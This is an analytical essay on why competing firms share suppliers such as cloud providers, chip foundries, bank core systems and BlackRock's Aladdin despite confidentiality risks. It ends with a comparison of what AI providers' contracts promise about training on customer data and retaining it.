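Resetting the software also removes experience that clients value. Companies paid extra for a competitor's former auditor and preferred a competitor's former bank, presumably because of what these suppliers had learned there. A truck maker that uses a reset agent protects its own secrets but gains none of its rivals' experience. A provider could restore that benefit by letting the model's shared weights learn continually from every customer. The model would then resemble a single partner who audits all the competitors at once, an arrangement that companies in the study by Kang and colleagues avoided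 when they had secrets to lose.

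## What happened when rivals moved to the same clouds and business software

Cloud companies had to keep rival customers' data apart long before AI providers did. A cloud company rents out computing power and storage in its own data centres. If two competing truck makers rent from the same company, their drawings and price lists are stored in the same building, sometimes on the same machine. Cloud companies protect their customers' secrets mainly with software, whereas audit firms rely on separate partners and professional duty.

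### How one system keeps its tenants apart

A program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Each virtual computer can use only the memory and disk space that the hypervisor assigns to it, so Firm A's programs cannot read Firm B's data even when the two firms share a chip.

Customers of business software often share more than a machine. They may all use one running copy of the program and one database. Each record carries a label for the customer it belongs to, and the program adds that label to every search, so a sales engineer at Firm A who looks up "gearbox" sees only Firm A's records. If a programmer forgets the label in one place, the same search could also return Firm B's records.

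Each firm decides who can do what inside its own tenant. It might let sales engineers read old bids but allow only two directors to open the cost file. The operator also encrypts stored files so that only someone with the right key can read them. The operator usually manages the keys, but a cautious customer can control its own key and withdraw it to make its files unreadable.

Few customers can inspect a data centre themselves, so they rely on outside auditors. An auditor might check whether departing employees lost access, or whether the operator logs every time its staff enter a customer's system. The auditor then issues a report, such as the SOC 2 report common in the United States, or a certificate under the international standard ISO 27001. These documents are good evidence that an operator follows its procedures, but they cannot prove that its software contains no mistakes.

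### What the operator can still see

Encryption protects a file while it sits on a disk or travels over a network, but most programs need readable data to work on. To find last year's bid for a ladder truck, for example, the system has to decrypt the bids and search them. While the bids are decrypted, the cloud operator's rules and the design of its machines keep its staff out, and encryption does little. Some newer processors reduce this exposure by keeping a program's memory encrypted as well. *Amazon accuses Walmart of bullying in cloud computing clash*, a 2017 BBC report, therefore oversimplified in stating that encryption prevents staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, from looking into customers' data.

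Even when a customer's data is completely sealed off, the cloud company knows who the customer is, which services it uses, how much data it stores, when its computers are busiest and what it pays. If a retailer's computing use doubles every Friday in November, the cloud company can make a fair guess about its sales. A supplier of business software usually knows more, because its program handles the customer's documents and may record which features people use.

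### Early fears and later adoption

IT managers surveyed by the research firm IDC in 2008 and 2009 ranked security as the greatest drawback of the cloud. If confidentiality concerns fragment markets, companies should have kept their secrets on their own machines, or competitors should have spread out across many clouds.

Companies moved much of their work to the cloud even though their rivals used the same providers. By 2025 the cloud ran 36 percent of all computing workloads, the same share as companies' own premises, according to an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Many company secrets may therefore have stayed on premises.

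The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report* (2024) describes interviews that a research agency held in early 2024 with people responsible for cloud services at 50 medium and large customers. These customers valued reliability, a wide range of services and products their staff already knew. Many also picked the cloud that their partners and clients used, so companies in the same trade could end up with the same supplier. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was common in fields that need high security, such as law. Many law firms had settled on it even though they have strict duties of confidentiality and regularly act against each other.

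A couple of the companies saw a risk that Amazon would develop competing services. They used AWS anyway, partly because it kept them close to Amazon's innovations. But everyone interviewed was already a cloud customer, so the interviews cannot show how many companies avoided the cloud for fear of exposing their secrets.

### Netflix and Walmart

Netflix began moving to the cloud in August 2008, after a corrupted database stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days. Netflix says it chose AWS for its scale and its broad set of services.

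Amazon was becoming a direct competitor at the time, and from 2011 it streamed films to Prime members. Netflix still moved its large-scale data analysis to Amazon's cloud, AWS, in 2013 and its billing and payments in 2014, though it kept its own hardware for delivering video to viewers (InformationWeek, *Netflix Completes Its Cloud Journey*). By February 2016, its streaming could not work without AWS (Wieczner, 2016, *Netflix Now Depends On Amazon More than Ever Before*). Two months later, Amazon announced that it would sell Prime Video as a separate subscription (Ingram, 2016, *Amazon Is Only the Tip of the Iceberg for Netflix*). Netflix stayed on AWS, which still advertises it as a customer, with more than 280 million members.

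Records of what those members watch, and where they give up on a series, would be very useful to Amazon's film studio. Netflix evidently thought the better service was worth the risk. In the supplier-choice condition Q > p × L + E, Q was large for Netflix because AWS had the widest range of services. E, the expected loss from the supplier becoming a competitor, was close to zero because Amazon was going to stream films whatever Netflix did. Amazon also had a strong reason to keep p, the chance of a leak, low, because thousands of other companies would have reconsidered AWS if it had passed Netflix's data to Prime Video.

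Walmart came to the opposite conclusion. In June 2017, days after Amazon agreed to buy the grocery chain Whole Foods, the Wall Street Journal reported that Walmart was telling some technology companies not to run its applications on AWS if they wanted its business (Fox Business, *Wal-Mart to vendors*). According to Fortune (2017), Bob Muglia, chief executive of the data company Snowflake, told the Journal that a Walmart partner wanted to use Snowflake but learned that the service had to run on Azure. At that time, Snowflake ran only on AWS.

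Walmart said that vendors could choose any cloud, but that in some cases it would "prefer our most sensitive data isn't sitting on a competitor's platform" (SiliconANGLE, 2017). Amazon accused Walmart of bullying suppliers and denied that AWS supports Amazon's retail business.

Secrecy was only part of Walmart's motive. Fox Business also described the company as unwilling to give Amazon any business, and money paid to AWS helps a competitor even if nobody looks at the data.

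Walmart was willing to use a cloud that other retailers also used. It kept most of its data on its own servers, but it bought services from Microsoft, among others, and signed a five-year agreement with Microsoft in 2018. One high-spending retailer in the CMA's interviews chose Azure because about sixty of its staff had experience with Microsoft's products. Darrow (2017) noted that retailers wary of a competitor's cloud could by then turn to Microsoft or Google. Snowflake began offering its service on Azure in 2018.

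Walmart therefore avoided a supplier that competed with it but accepted one that also served its competitors. If every retailer did the same, they could all use a single cloud other than Amazon's. Among AI customers, the consultants and software companies whose markets OpenAI and Anthropic have entered are most like Walmart. A fire-truck maker, whose market they have not entered, is more like a retailer choosing between Azure and Google.

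### How concentrated the cloud became

Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of market shares. Adding up the squares of these shares gives a rough Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration.

| Supplier | Share of spending (%) | Points in the index |
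|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba and Oracle | 4 each | 32 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2 each | 12 |
| Twelve companies | about 1 each | 12 |
| **Total** | **about 90** | **1,358** |

Smaller companies hold the remaining tenth of the market and add at most 10 points. Because Synergy rounds the shares it reports, the true figure could be nearly 100 points higher or lower, but it would still be in the moderately concentrated range of 1,000 to 1,800.

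The three leaders' combined share has hardly changed. It rose from 61 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It returned to 61 percent in 2026 as AWS lost share and new suppliers of AI computing grew quickly. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

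A company in Europe has less choice than the worldwide figure suggests, since that figure covers a wider range of services and includes Chinese companies that sell mostly at home. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Summary of final decision* (2025) looks at basic computing, storage and networking in the UK and the European Economic Area. Microsoft and AWS each had between 30 and 40 percent of that market in 2024, and Google had between 5 and 10 percent. Even at the bottom of those ranges, the three companies contribute

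30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825

which is already above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Services for building and running applications are less concentrated. Microsoft had 20 to 30 percent of this market and AWS 10 to 20 percent, and many independent software companies compete with them. But those companies often run their products on the same leaders' infrastructure. Two rivals could buy from different software companies and both still have their data on AWS.

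The CMA describes Microsoft's shares in business software only as "moderate to high", which is too vague to calculate a concentration index. The products include Windows, the SQL Server database and Microsoft's office programs. A company with 42.5 percent of a market would push the index past 1,800 by itself, because 42.5² is 1,806. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) calls Microsoft's products core to the IT of most UK businesses. Many of those businesses compete with each other, so rivals routinely write their plans in the same company's software.

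### Scale, switching costs and licensing

The CMA's final decision gives several reasons why cloud infrastructure is concentrated. A newcomer has to spend heavily on data centres and networks, and cannot recover most of that money if it fails. Large providers also have lower average costs, and customers like a supplier with many services.

Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch clouds in a year. At that rate, more than 90 percent would still be with the same provider after ten years. Customers who leave face egress fees, which are charges for moving data out, and each cloud has features that do not work on the others. Customers in the CMA's interviews compared switching to moving house. Egress fees were rarely their main concern, though companies with a lot of stored data found them a deterrent.

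Licensing adds to Microsoft's advantage. For some products, Microsoft charges AWS and Google more than it charges customers who run the same software on Azure. A truck maker that depends on SQL Server may therefore find Azure cheaper, regardless of how safe it thinks its confidential price list would be there.

The CMA did not list secrecy among the harmful features it identified. Its inquiry was about competition between clouds, so it may have missed companies that kept their most sensitive work in their own data centres. Yet the interviews suggest that even private data centres are often built for reasons other than secrecy. A couple of companies had built their own because renting AI chips was expensive, and a couple because it was expensive to move large amounts of data between clouds.

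Demands for confidentiality may even have helped the big clouds a little. In the CMA's *Appendix B*, several providers say security and data protection are important for winning and keeping customers. Banks in the interviews needed a cloud that could meet their regulators' audit and reporting rules, which leaves fewer providers to choose from. This fits the idea that the fixed costs of security favour large suppliers, but the CMA did not measure the effect, and the cost of data centres alone could explain most of the concentration.

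A better test of switching costs is now under way. In March 2026 AWS and Microsoft agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who change provider, to lower them for those who use several clouds, and to connect their data centres directly. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of moving. If fees and technical barriers were holding customers in place, more should now leave, and if few do, scale and habit probably matter more. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* notes that the CMA accepted these voluntary steps instead of opening the formal cases its own inquiry had recommended. By October the CMA thought the companies could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

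The CMA opened a formal case on Microsoft's business software and, in October 2026, proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose rules on how the company treats customers and competitors. The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* (2026) lists bundling, high switching costs and cloud licensing among the CMA's targets. A final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

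AI agents are one reason for the case. In most UK firms, the documents that a bid agent needs are stored in Microsoft's programs, and some competitors have told the CMA that they face limits on connecting their products to that software. Suppose twenty truck makers keep their files in twenty sealed Microsoft tenants. Microsoft learns none of their prices, but if its own agent can open the files more easily than a competitor's agent, all twenty have a reason to use it. Where firms store customer knowledge can then determine who supplies their agents, even if every tenant stays secure.

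### When the separation failed

The barriers that separate one customer's data from another's have failed at large suppliers. In 2021 researchers at the security company Wiz found a flaw in Cosmos DB, a database service on Microsoft's Azure cloud, that gave them the keys to thousands of other customers' databases. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had no evidence that anyone else had used it. Two years later, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China obtained one of the company's signing keys, used it to forge sign-ins, and read email at about two dozen organisations, including parts of the American government.

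Microsoft's share of cloud infrastructure in the UK and the European Economic Area grew between 2020 and 2024, according to the CMA's figures, although both failures happened in that period. Some customers may have left, and others may have moved their most sensitive files while keeping the rest on Azure, but not in numbers large enough to reduce Microsoft's share.

A customer that stays with its cloud may still have lost confidence in it, because leaving means rebuilding its systems and perhaps depending on another cloud with undiscovered flaws. Customers of AI agents could end up in the same position. If a provider's isolation failed after they had spent years building their tests and connections around its model, most might stay, and the threat of losing their business would then protect them less than they had counted on when they signed up.

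### What software companies learn across customers

A supplier can keep each customer's data separate and still learn from all of them. The simplest method is product analytics, which means counting what people do in a program, such as how often they open a menu and close it without choosing anything.

Benchmarking goes further. Customers contribute a figure, such as their average delivery time, and see how they compare with the average for their industry. The danger is greatest in small groups. If n firms contribute and the average is m, a firm whose own figure is x can work out the average of all the others:

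(n × m − x) / (n − 1)

Suppose two truck makers contribute their delivery times to a benchmark, and the average is 17 weeks. A maker that takes 14 weeks can work out that its rival takes 2 × 17 − 14 = 20. With twenty contributors and the same average, it learns only that the other nineteen take a little over 17 weeks on average. A supplier can limit the risk by refusing to publish averages for small groups, but that rules out benchmarks in the industries with the fewest competitors.

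Machine learning has caused the most argument because it can draw on the content of messages and files. In May 2024, customers of Slack, a workplace messaging service, noticed a sentence in its privacy principles that began "To develop AI/ML models, our systems analyse Customer Data" and gave messages, content and files as examples. To opt out, a company had to have a workspace owner email Slack. The Stack's *Slack is scraping your messages and files to train AI by default* found the same wording in an October 2023 version of the page, so it had been public for at least seven months before the dispute.

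ITPro's *Slack refutes claims that customer data is used to train AI models* reported that the engineer and writer Gergely Orosz called it unacceptable for Slack to include paying customers in model training by default. Slack answered that these models recommended channels and emoji and ranked search results. It said it used no customer data to train the large language models behind its paid add-on, Slack AI, and Stanford University IT's *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024) repeated this to the university's users. Slack also said that it did not build its shared models in a way that let them memorise or reproduce customer data, and it rewrote the page.

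Slack's defence was partly reasonable, because learning that people who join one channel often join another is very different from learning a truck maker's margins. But Slack was still learning across customers from confidential workplaces, and many customers had not realised they were taking part. The Stack later reported that numerous users shut down their workspaces, but it gave no count, so the report doesn't show whether Slack lost much business.

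Customers who opted out would still benefit from Slack's shared models, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Slack's Sneaky A.I. Training Policy*. This gave each company a reason to opt out, since it would still get better search results without contributing data. If every company had opted out, Slack would have had no customer data to improve search with. Including everyone by default avoids that outcome because most customers never change the setting.

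Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira and the document-sharing program Confluence, has since gone further. Since 17 August 2026, according to its notice, it has used customers' data to improve its AI features for all customers, after removing identifying details and combining the data. It divides the data into two kinds. In-app data is what people write, such as task descriptions and Confluence pages. Metadata describes how teams work, including how complex their workflows are. A truck maker's metadata might show that orders with many design changes tend to run late, without revealing what the changes were.

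Atlassian's customers can refuse more data collection on more expensive plans. On the two cheapest plans, Atlassian collects both metadata and in-app data by default, though administrators can switch off the in-app collection, according to ITdaily's *Atlassian to use customer data for AI training*. ITdaily and UC Today both report that metadata collection is compulsory on every plan except the most expensive. A large manufacturer can pay for that plan and opt out, but a small one that can't afford it has to contribute its metadata or find another supplier.

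This resembles the bargain Patel expects AI providers to offer, in which customers who share their data get better terms. It supports his forecast less than it seems to, because the data that customers on cheaper plans must share is less revealing than the data they can withhold. Atlassian lets administrators withhold what their employees write, which would include a truck maker's prices and plans.

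At least one competitor, the software-development company GitLab, promises in *Atlassian will train on your data* (2026) not to train AI on customer data under any of its plans. GitLab wants Atlassian's customers, so its warnings deserve some caution, but the offer shows that a supplier can compete on its data terms. A company that accepts the offer can still share a supplier with its rivals, since they can become GitLab customers too.

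## What happened when rivals outsourced manufacturing and core operations

Some companies go further than storing files in a shared cloud and outsource part of designing or making their products. Nvidia and AMD, which compete to sell AI chips, both rely on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Most American banks keep their customers' accounts on systems from one of three suppliers. The investment companies Vanguard and State Street use software owned by BlackRock, their largest competitor.

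### A complete design in someone else's factory

A foundry is a factory that makes chips for other companies. Each customer sends it a file with the position of every transistor and wire, which the foundry uses to make the masks that print the pattern onto silicon. The file gives the foundry the finished design months before anyone can buy the chip, though not the designers' reasons or the higher-level code they worked in. The foundry also knows how many chips each customer has ordered.

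Part of this secrecy ends when the chip goes on sale, because anyone can then buy one, strip it layer by layer and photograph the circuits, as specialist firms do. A leak of the chip's design would do the most harm before launch, whereas a leak of how a truck maker sets prices could help a competitor for years.

TSMC keeps each customer's files and masks separate and limits which employees can access them. It has also promised, since its founding in 1987, not to design or sell chips under its own name. A customer still has to trust TSMC not to share its design with another customer, but it doesn't have to worry that TSMC will use the design in a competing product.

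### What a foundry learns from every wafer

Making chips for many customers improves a foundry's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple textbook model assumes that fatal defects fall at random across the wafer:

Y = e^(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the area of one chip in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If a new process starts with D = 0.5, a 1 cm² phone chip has a yield of 61 percent, but an 8 cm² AI chip has a yield of only 2 percent, which makes it prohibitively expensive. If two years of phone orders help the foundry cut D to 0.1, the yields rise to 90 and 45 percent. The phone company's orders have then made the AI company's chip affordable without either company seeing the other's design.

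Apple's iPhone processor of 2020 was among the first chips made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, and Nvidia's data-centre chips followed on a variant of it in 2022. By the third quarter of 2025, both companies were placing very large orders at the same time. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, attributed TSMC's growth that quarter to Apple stocking up for new iPhones and Nvidia's Blackwell chips reaching peak production.

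The foundry can learn from every customer's chips because most defects come from dust, uneven chemicals or badly adjusted machines, and have little to do with any particular design. Engineers find many of these defects by measuring small test patterns in the gaps between chips, and repairing a machine improves the chips it makes for every customer.

Other failures depend on the design, for example when a certain arrangement of wires prints badly. The foundry can forbid that arrangement in the design rules it gives to all its customers. Customers then learn what to avoid without learning whose chip failed, though an expert might guess from a new rule what someone was trying to build.

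The first customer on a new process pays for some of this learning, because it buys while yields are low and its competitors get the improved process later. In return, it gets a head start. It doesn't give away what makes its own chips better, because chip designers don't compete on manufacturing knowledge such as how to keep dust off a wafer.

An AI provider can't always separate general lessons from a client's secrets as neatly as a contract manufacturer can. Teaching a model to read long tables is like learning to repair a factory machine, but a model that learns how one truck maker decides which contracts to pursue has learned something closer to the client's product design.

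### How concentrated foundries became

TSMC's share of foundry revenue reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026) puts Samsung second with 5.9 percent and the Chinese foundry SMIC third with 5.4 percent. These three alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of

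72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² = 5,320

or nearly three times the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. TSMC's share had been 53.1 percent in the third quarter of 2021, as Jeong reported in *The 3Q Foundry Market Grew by 12%... TSMC-Samsung Gap Slightly Widened*.

The need to protect designs clearly did not divide the chip foundry market, and it may have helped concentrate it. Competitors trust TSMC with their designs, so it can combine their orders in the same factories. The combined volume pays for better machines and helps TSMC learn faster. A foundry that half the industry refused to use would have to spread the same costs over fewer wafers.

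An advanced chip factory costs roughly $20 billion to build. If it produces 50,000 wafers a month for five years, construction alone adds about $6,700 to the cost of each wafer. At half that volume, it adds about $13,300.

### Was it neutrality or scale?

Samsung makes chips for other companies while selling its own phones and phone processors. It made the iPhone's processors until Apple began moving them to TSMC in 2014. Apple had sued Samsung in 2011 for copying the iPhone, so it had an obvious reason not to show Samsung its next processor. But Apple took years to move its processor orders, and it kept buying Samsung's screens and memory chips.

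Qualcomm's experience suggests that quality mattered at least as much. Its phone processors compete with Samsung's Exynos line, yet it chose Samsung to make its top processors for 2021 and early 2022. After complaints that these chips ran hot, Qualcomm moved production to TSMC, whose version of a nearly identical design used noticeably less power.

Samsung's share of the foundry market dropped from 11.5 to 9.3 percent in a single quarter of 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024) and has fallen by more than a third since then. Samsung's conflict of interest might explain why its share was small, but it does not explain the decline well, because Samsung was already competing with its customers before its share fell. Demand for AI chips is a better explanation. 蘇 (2026) reports in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* that Samsung's foundry revenue grew by 1.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while TSMC's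 grew by 12.1 percent because AI chips kept its most advanced production lines full.

New technology alone has not brought customers back either. Samsung and Intel both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But the chips it names, Samsung's Exynos 2600 and Intel's Panther Lake, were the companies' own products. Outside customers may have been waiting for proof that these factories could make good chips in large numbers, or they may have preferred a manufacturer that didn't compete with them.

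Foundries as neutral as TSMC are a better test of whether neutrality is enough to win customers. GlobalFoundries and the Taiwanese company UMC also make chips only for others, but they had 3.8 and 4.2 percent of the market at the end of 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because of the cost, and AMD had TSMC make the chips it had planned to order from GlobalFoundries. If neutrality were enough, both companies would be much larger.

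Scale therefore explains most of TSMC's lead over other neutral foundries. Neutrality may explain part of its lead over Samsung, which had the money to keep up, but Samsung's quality problems make it hard to say how much.

### Three companies behind most American banks

A bank's core system records deposits and withdrawals, processes loans and keeps the accounts. Two banks in the same town may both rent theirs from Fiserv, which then holds the names, balances and loan rates of both banks' customers. If one bank saw the other's records, it could win over the other's largest depositors by offering them a slightly better rate.

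Each bank's staff can open only their own bank's records. American privacy law also restricts what a supplier may do with depositors' information, and federal regulators can examine the supplier as well as the bank. The banks' trade group has asked for easier access to what regulators know about core providers, according to American Banker's *Banks say core provider power needs to be checked*.

The Kansas City Fed's *Market Structure of Core Banking Services Providers*, from one of the regional arms of the US central bank, gives these shares for the three largest suppliers:

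| Supplier | Share of banks, 2022 (%) | Share of credit unions, 2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fiserv | 42 | 31 |
| Jack Henry | 21 | 12 |
| FIS | 9 | 3 |
| **All three** | **72** | **46** |

The three suppliers' shares of banks give an index of at least 42² + 21² + 9² = 2,286. These shares are based on the number of banks rather than spending, so a village bank counts as much as a regional one. FIS, for example, has a small share in the table but led among banks with more than $10 billion in assets in 2019. The research firm Celent puts the three suppliers' combined share higher, at 90 percent of banks with less than $1 billion in revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Community Banks Voice Frustration With Core Tech Providers*. That group includes nearly all American banks.

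In the table, credit unions are spread over more suppliers than banks are, even though they have less to fear from sharing one. Credit unions are cooperatives, many serve only one employer or area, and some let each other's members use their branches. The comparison does not support the idea that secrecy divides the market among more suppliers, but it is a rough test because the two surveys are two years apart and some suppliers work only for credit unions.

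The Kansas City Fed says the three companies grew largely by buying others. In 2022, Fiserv bought Finxact, a promising newcomer with a more modern system.

### Unhappy customers who stay

Banks rarely leave their core providers. In the 2022 survey, 61 percent had been with the same one for more than ten years, and another 20 percent for five to ten. Many stayed despite being dissatisfied, including 46 percent of the banks that used one of the three largest suppliers and 27 percent of those that used a smaller one.

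Moving a bank's accounts to another system is expensive and risky, and the contracts make it harder. They can run to hundreds of pages, and the fee for leaving early may be unclear until the bank tries to leave. In 2020, Millington Bank in New Jersey, which faced a possible $4 million bill from FIS, sued the company over its contract tactics.

The American Bankers Association's *ABA Survey* (2025) reports that 19 percent of banks surveyed in 2024 were likely to change provider at their next renewal. The main reasons were customer service and disappointment with the provider. Two years earlier, banks had complained about outdated products and poor connections to other software. Confidentiality was not among the main reasons in either survey. Some banks may worry about it but see no reason to switch because they don't expect another provider to be safer.

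Core providers also learn from their customers without needing access to depositors' data. The Kansas City Fed found contracts that make the provider the sole owner of any changes and improvements to the core software. If a bank pays for a better way to process farm loans, the provider could sell that improvement to a competing bank while keeping both banks' records separate.

A truck maker should look for the same clause in a contract for AI agents. The company might keep all its old bids confidential and still give away the instructions and tests used to teach the agent to write good ones.

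### BlackRock's Aladdin

Aladdin is a system that investment firms use to choose, trade and monitor their holdings. It grew out of a ledger for bond portfolios that BlackRock built soon after its founding in 1988, and BlackRock has sold Aladdin since 2000. Aladdin may hold a firm's positions, risk estimates and planned trades, depending on how much of the system the firm uses.

BlackRock manages $14 trillion, so many of Aladdin's customers compete with its owner. Henderson and Walker (2020), in *BlackRock's black box*, found that Vanguard and State Street's investment arm, the largest fund managers after BlackRock, both used Aladdin. They counted $21.6 trillion on the system from only a third of its 240 clients. By 2023 Aladdin had more than 130,000 users in 70 countries, according to Fortune (2023). BlackRock's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists $2.0 billion in revenue from technology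 and data subscriptions, mostly from Aladdin, which is about 8 percent of the company's $24.2 billion total.

These figures don't give a reliable market share, because one client may run its whole business on Aladdin while another uses it for a few risk reports. Vanguard used it to supplement its own risk tools, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock expands risk analytics tool to wealth managers overseeing billions in assets*. Aladdin also has competitors, including Charles River, which State Street bought for $2.6 billion in 2018, and a system sold by the Danish company SimCorp.

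### How BlackRock separates itself from its customers

The greatest danger for an Aladdin customer is that someone at BlackRock will learn what it plans to trade. If BlackRock's fund managers knew that a competitor was about to sell $1 billion of a company's bonds, they could sell first at a better price.

BlackRock's brochure for its advisory clients describes policies against this kind of misuse. The policies generally forbid employees to use confidential information likely to affect an investor's decision to buy or sell a security, and they set up barriers that make such information less likely to pass between investment teams. They would probably cover a competitor's planned bond sale but might not cover its method of judging risk, which could be worth more in the long run. If they didn't, the competitor, as BlackRock's customer, would depend on its contract with BlackRock and on the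 technical separation between clients.

Some of the data in Aladdin is useful to every client and reveals nothing about any of them, such as a bond's payment schedule, currency and credit rating. Somebody has to check these details before the system can calculate risk. According to a customer story by the data company Snowflake, the same files support BlackRock's own funds and all Aladdin clients. BlackRock can therefore prepare the data once, and if one client reports a wrong payment date, it can correct the date for everyone. Like a foundry's cleaner machines, this shared work lowers costs as the number of customers grows.

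### Why a competitor's software was acceptable

Markets Media questions whether asset managers are wise to integrate their data with a rival's system. Many have evidently decided that the risk is tolerable, and the supplier-choice condition Q > p × L + E suggests why. E is close to zero, as it is for Netflix on Amazon's cloud, because BlackRock will compete with Vanguard whether or not Vanguard buys its software. Q therefore has to exceed little more than p × L, the chance of a leak times the harm it would do.

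L may be fairly small for Aladdin's best-known customers. Vanguard and State Street sell mainly index funds, which buy whatever is on a published list, and American funds must disclose their holdings regularly. A manager who picks unusual investments has much more to hide, so Vanguard's use of Aladdin doesn't show that every competitor would feel safe using it. The risk of prosecution for trading on a client's confidential plans also lowers p.

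A chip designer shows its manufacturer a complete unreleased product, so it has good reason to prefer a manufacturer that doesn't sell its own chips. Even so, Qualcomm used Samsung, which does, when the terms and quality seemed good enough. Neutrality seems to be one advantage among several rather than something every customer requires.

A consulting firm that now competes with its AI provider has more to lose than an index fund that uses BlackRock's Aladdin software, because the firm sells its methods and no law requires it to publish them.

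### The customer that left

By early 2020 only one large client had publicly left Aladdin, according to Henderson and Walker. The French investment company Amundi had bought Pioneer, an Italian fund manager that used Aladdin, and moved Pioneer to Amundi's own software. Amundi's chief executive, Yves Perrier, said, "I don't want to be dependent on a competitor."

Amundi has since begun selling its software to other investment firms, so one customer's departure gave the market another supplier. But Perrier talked about control and did not mention secrecy. A Los Angeles pension fund turned down Aladdin's risk tools partly over a different worry, "groupthink", the danger that investors who rely on the same warnings will all sell at once.

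Other well-known reversals also had different causes. JPMorgan Chase cancelled a $5 billion contract with IBM in 2004 and took thousands of technology workers back after a merger had made it large enough to run its own systems cheaply. Motorola ended a contract with the Taiwanese manufacturer BenQ after BenQ began selling phones under its own brand in China. That is a strong example of a customer punishing a supplier for competing with it, but again the problem was not a leak to another customer.

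It is hard to find clear cases of companies taking work back because a shared supplier exposed their secrets. The barriers suppliers keep between clients' information may work well, companies may keep quiet about leaks, or the most worried companies may never have outsourced the work.

### The suppliers and customers missing from the figures

TSMC, Fiserv and Aladdin are famous because rivals agreed to use them. Any list of successful shared suppliers leaves out the ones that rivals refused to use, so it makes sharing a supplier look easier than it is.

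TradeLens, a common system for tracking containers and exchanging shipping documents, failed. The shipping company Maersk launched it with IBM in 2018, and competing shipping lines hesitated to join a platform that Maersk partly owned. Several of the largest joined in 2019, but Maersk and IBM announced in 2022 that they would close it because it lacked the industry-wide cooperation it needed. Distrust of Maersk was probably not the only cause, since such a platform is of little use until ports and customs offices use it too.

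Market shares are similarly incomplete, because they usually count only work that companies buy from others. TrendForce leaves Samsung's own chip-design business out of its foundry figures, and Intel, which makes many of its own processors, does not appear in the top ten. The largest American banks have long run their own core systems.

As a hypothetical example, suppose foundries do 70 percent of all chipmaking, and ten companies that make only their own chips do 3 percent each. TSMC's 72.5 percent of foundry work would then be about 51 percent of all chipmaking, and the index would fall from 5,320 to about 2,700. The market would still be highly concentrated, but much less so than the foundry figures suggest.

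The same problem affects figures for AI. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may pay nothing to the company that developed it. If fear of leaks led half of all manufacturers to do this, a table of AI providers' revenue might still show one company far ahead, because it would leave out those manufacturers.

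## What AI contracts promise about customer data, and whether customers can check

A truck maker that rents a model instead of running its own depends on the provider's contract to keep rivals from learning its prices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all promise business customers not to train general models on their data by default. These promises have gaps, and customers have few ways to check whether a provider has kept them.

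### What the standard terms allow

The table compares the standard terms, though large customers can negotiate their own. Its entries on the training promises of Google, Microsoft and Amazon are based on Friedman's description from August 2026.

| Company | Promise about training | What it may still store |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Will not use customers' content to develop or improve its services unless they explicitly agree | Logs for detecting abuse, usually for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them |
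| Anthropic | Will not train models on customers' content | Text from its most powerful models for 30 days, with exceptions for some customers |
| Google | Will not train or fine-tune models on customers' data without permission | Text from Anthropic's most powerful models, which Google's cloud also offers |
| Microsoft | Will not use prompts to train or improve the base models it sells through Azure | Data from optional features and from abuse monitoring |
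| Amazon | Will not use text from Bedrock, its service for renting models, to train anyone's models | Text from certain models for up to 30 days, to detect abuse |

Zero data retention covers only part of an agent's work. OpenAI grants it only to customers it approves, and excludes file storage, searchable document stores, fine-tuning and its service for running agents. If a truck maker loads its old bids into OpenAI's document store, they stay there until the company deletes them. The company can avoid this by keeping the bids in its own database and sending OpenAI only the passages each request needs.

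A provider's employees may sometimes read the data it stores. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can open a retained conversation if, for example, an automated system has flagged it. A log they cannot alter records each access. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, and its staff may then read flagged content if the company is investigating a severe risk.

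Customers give up more when they volunteer feedback. Friedman notes that OpenAI's agreement gives the company broad rights to use it. Similarly, a thumbs-down can send Anthropic the whole conversation.

The promises don't cover usage data either. OpenAI's "system data" includes usage statistics, billing records and the schemas that customers write for structured answers, which list the fields for the model to fill in. A truck maker's schema might have fields for "buyer's last discount" and "autumn workshop delay", which would tell a reader something about how the company sets prices, even though the schema contains no prices.

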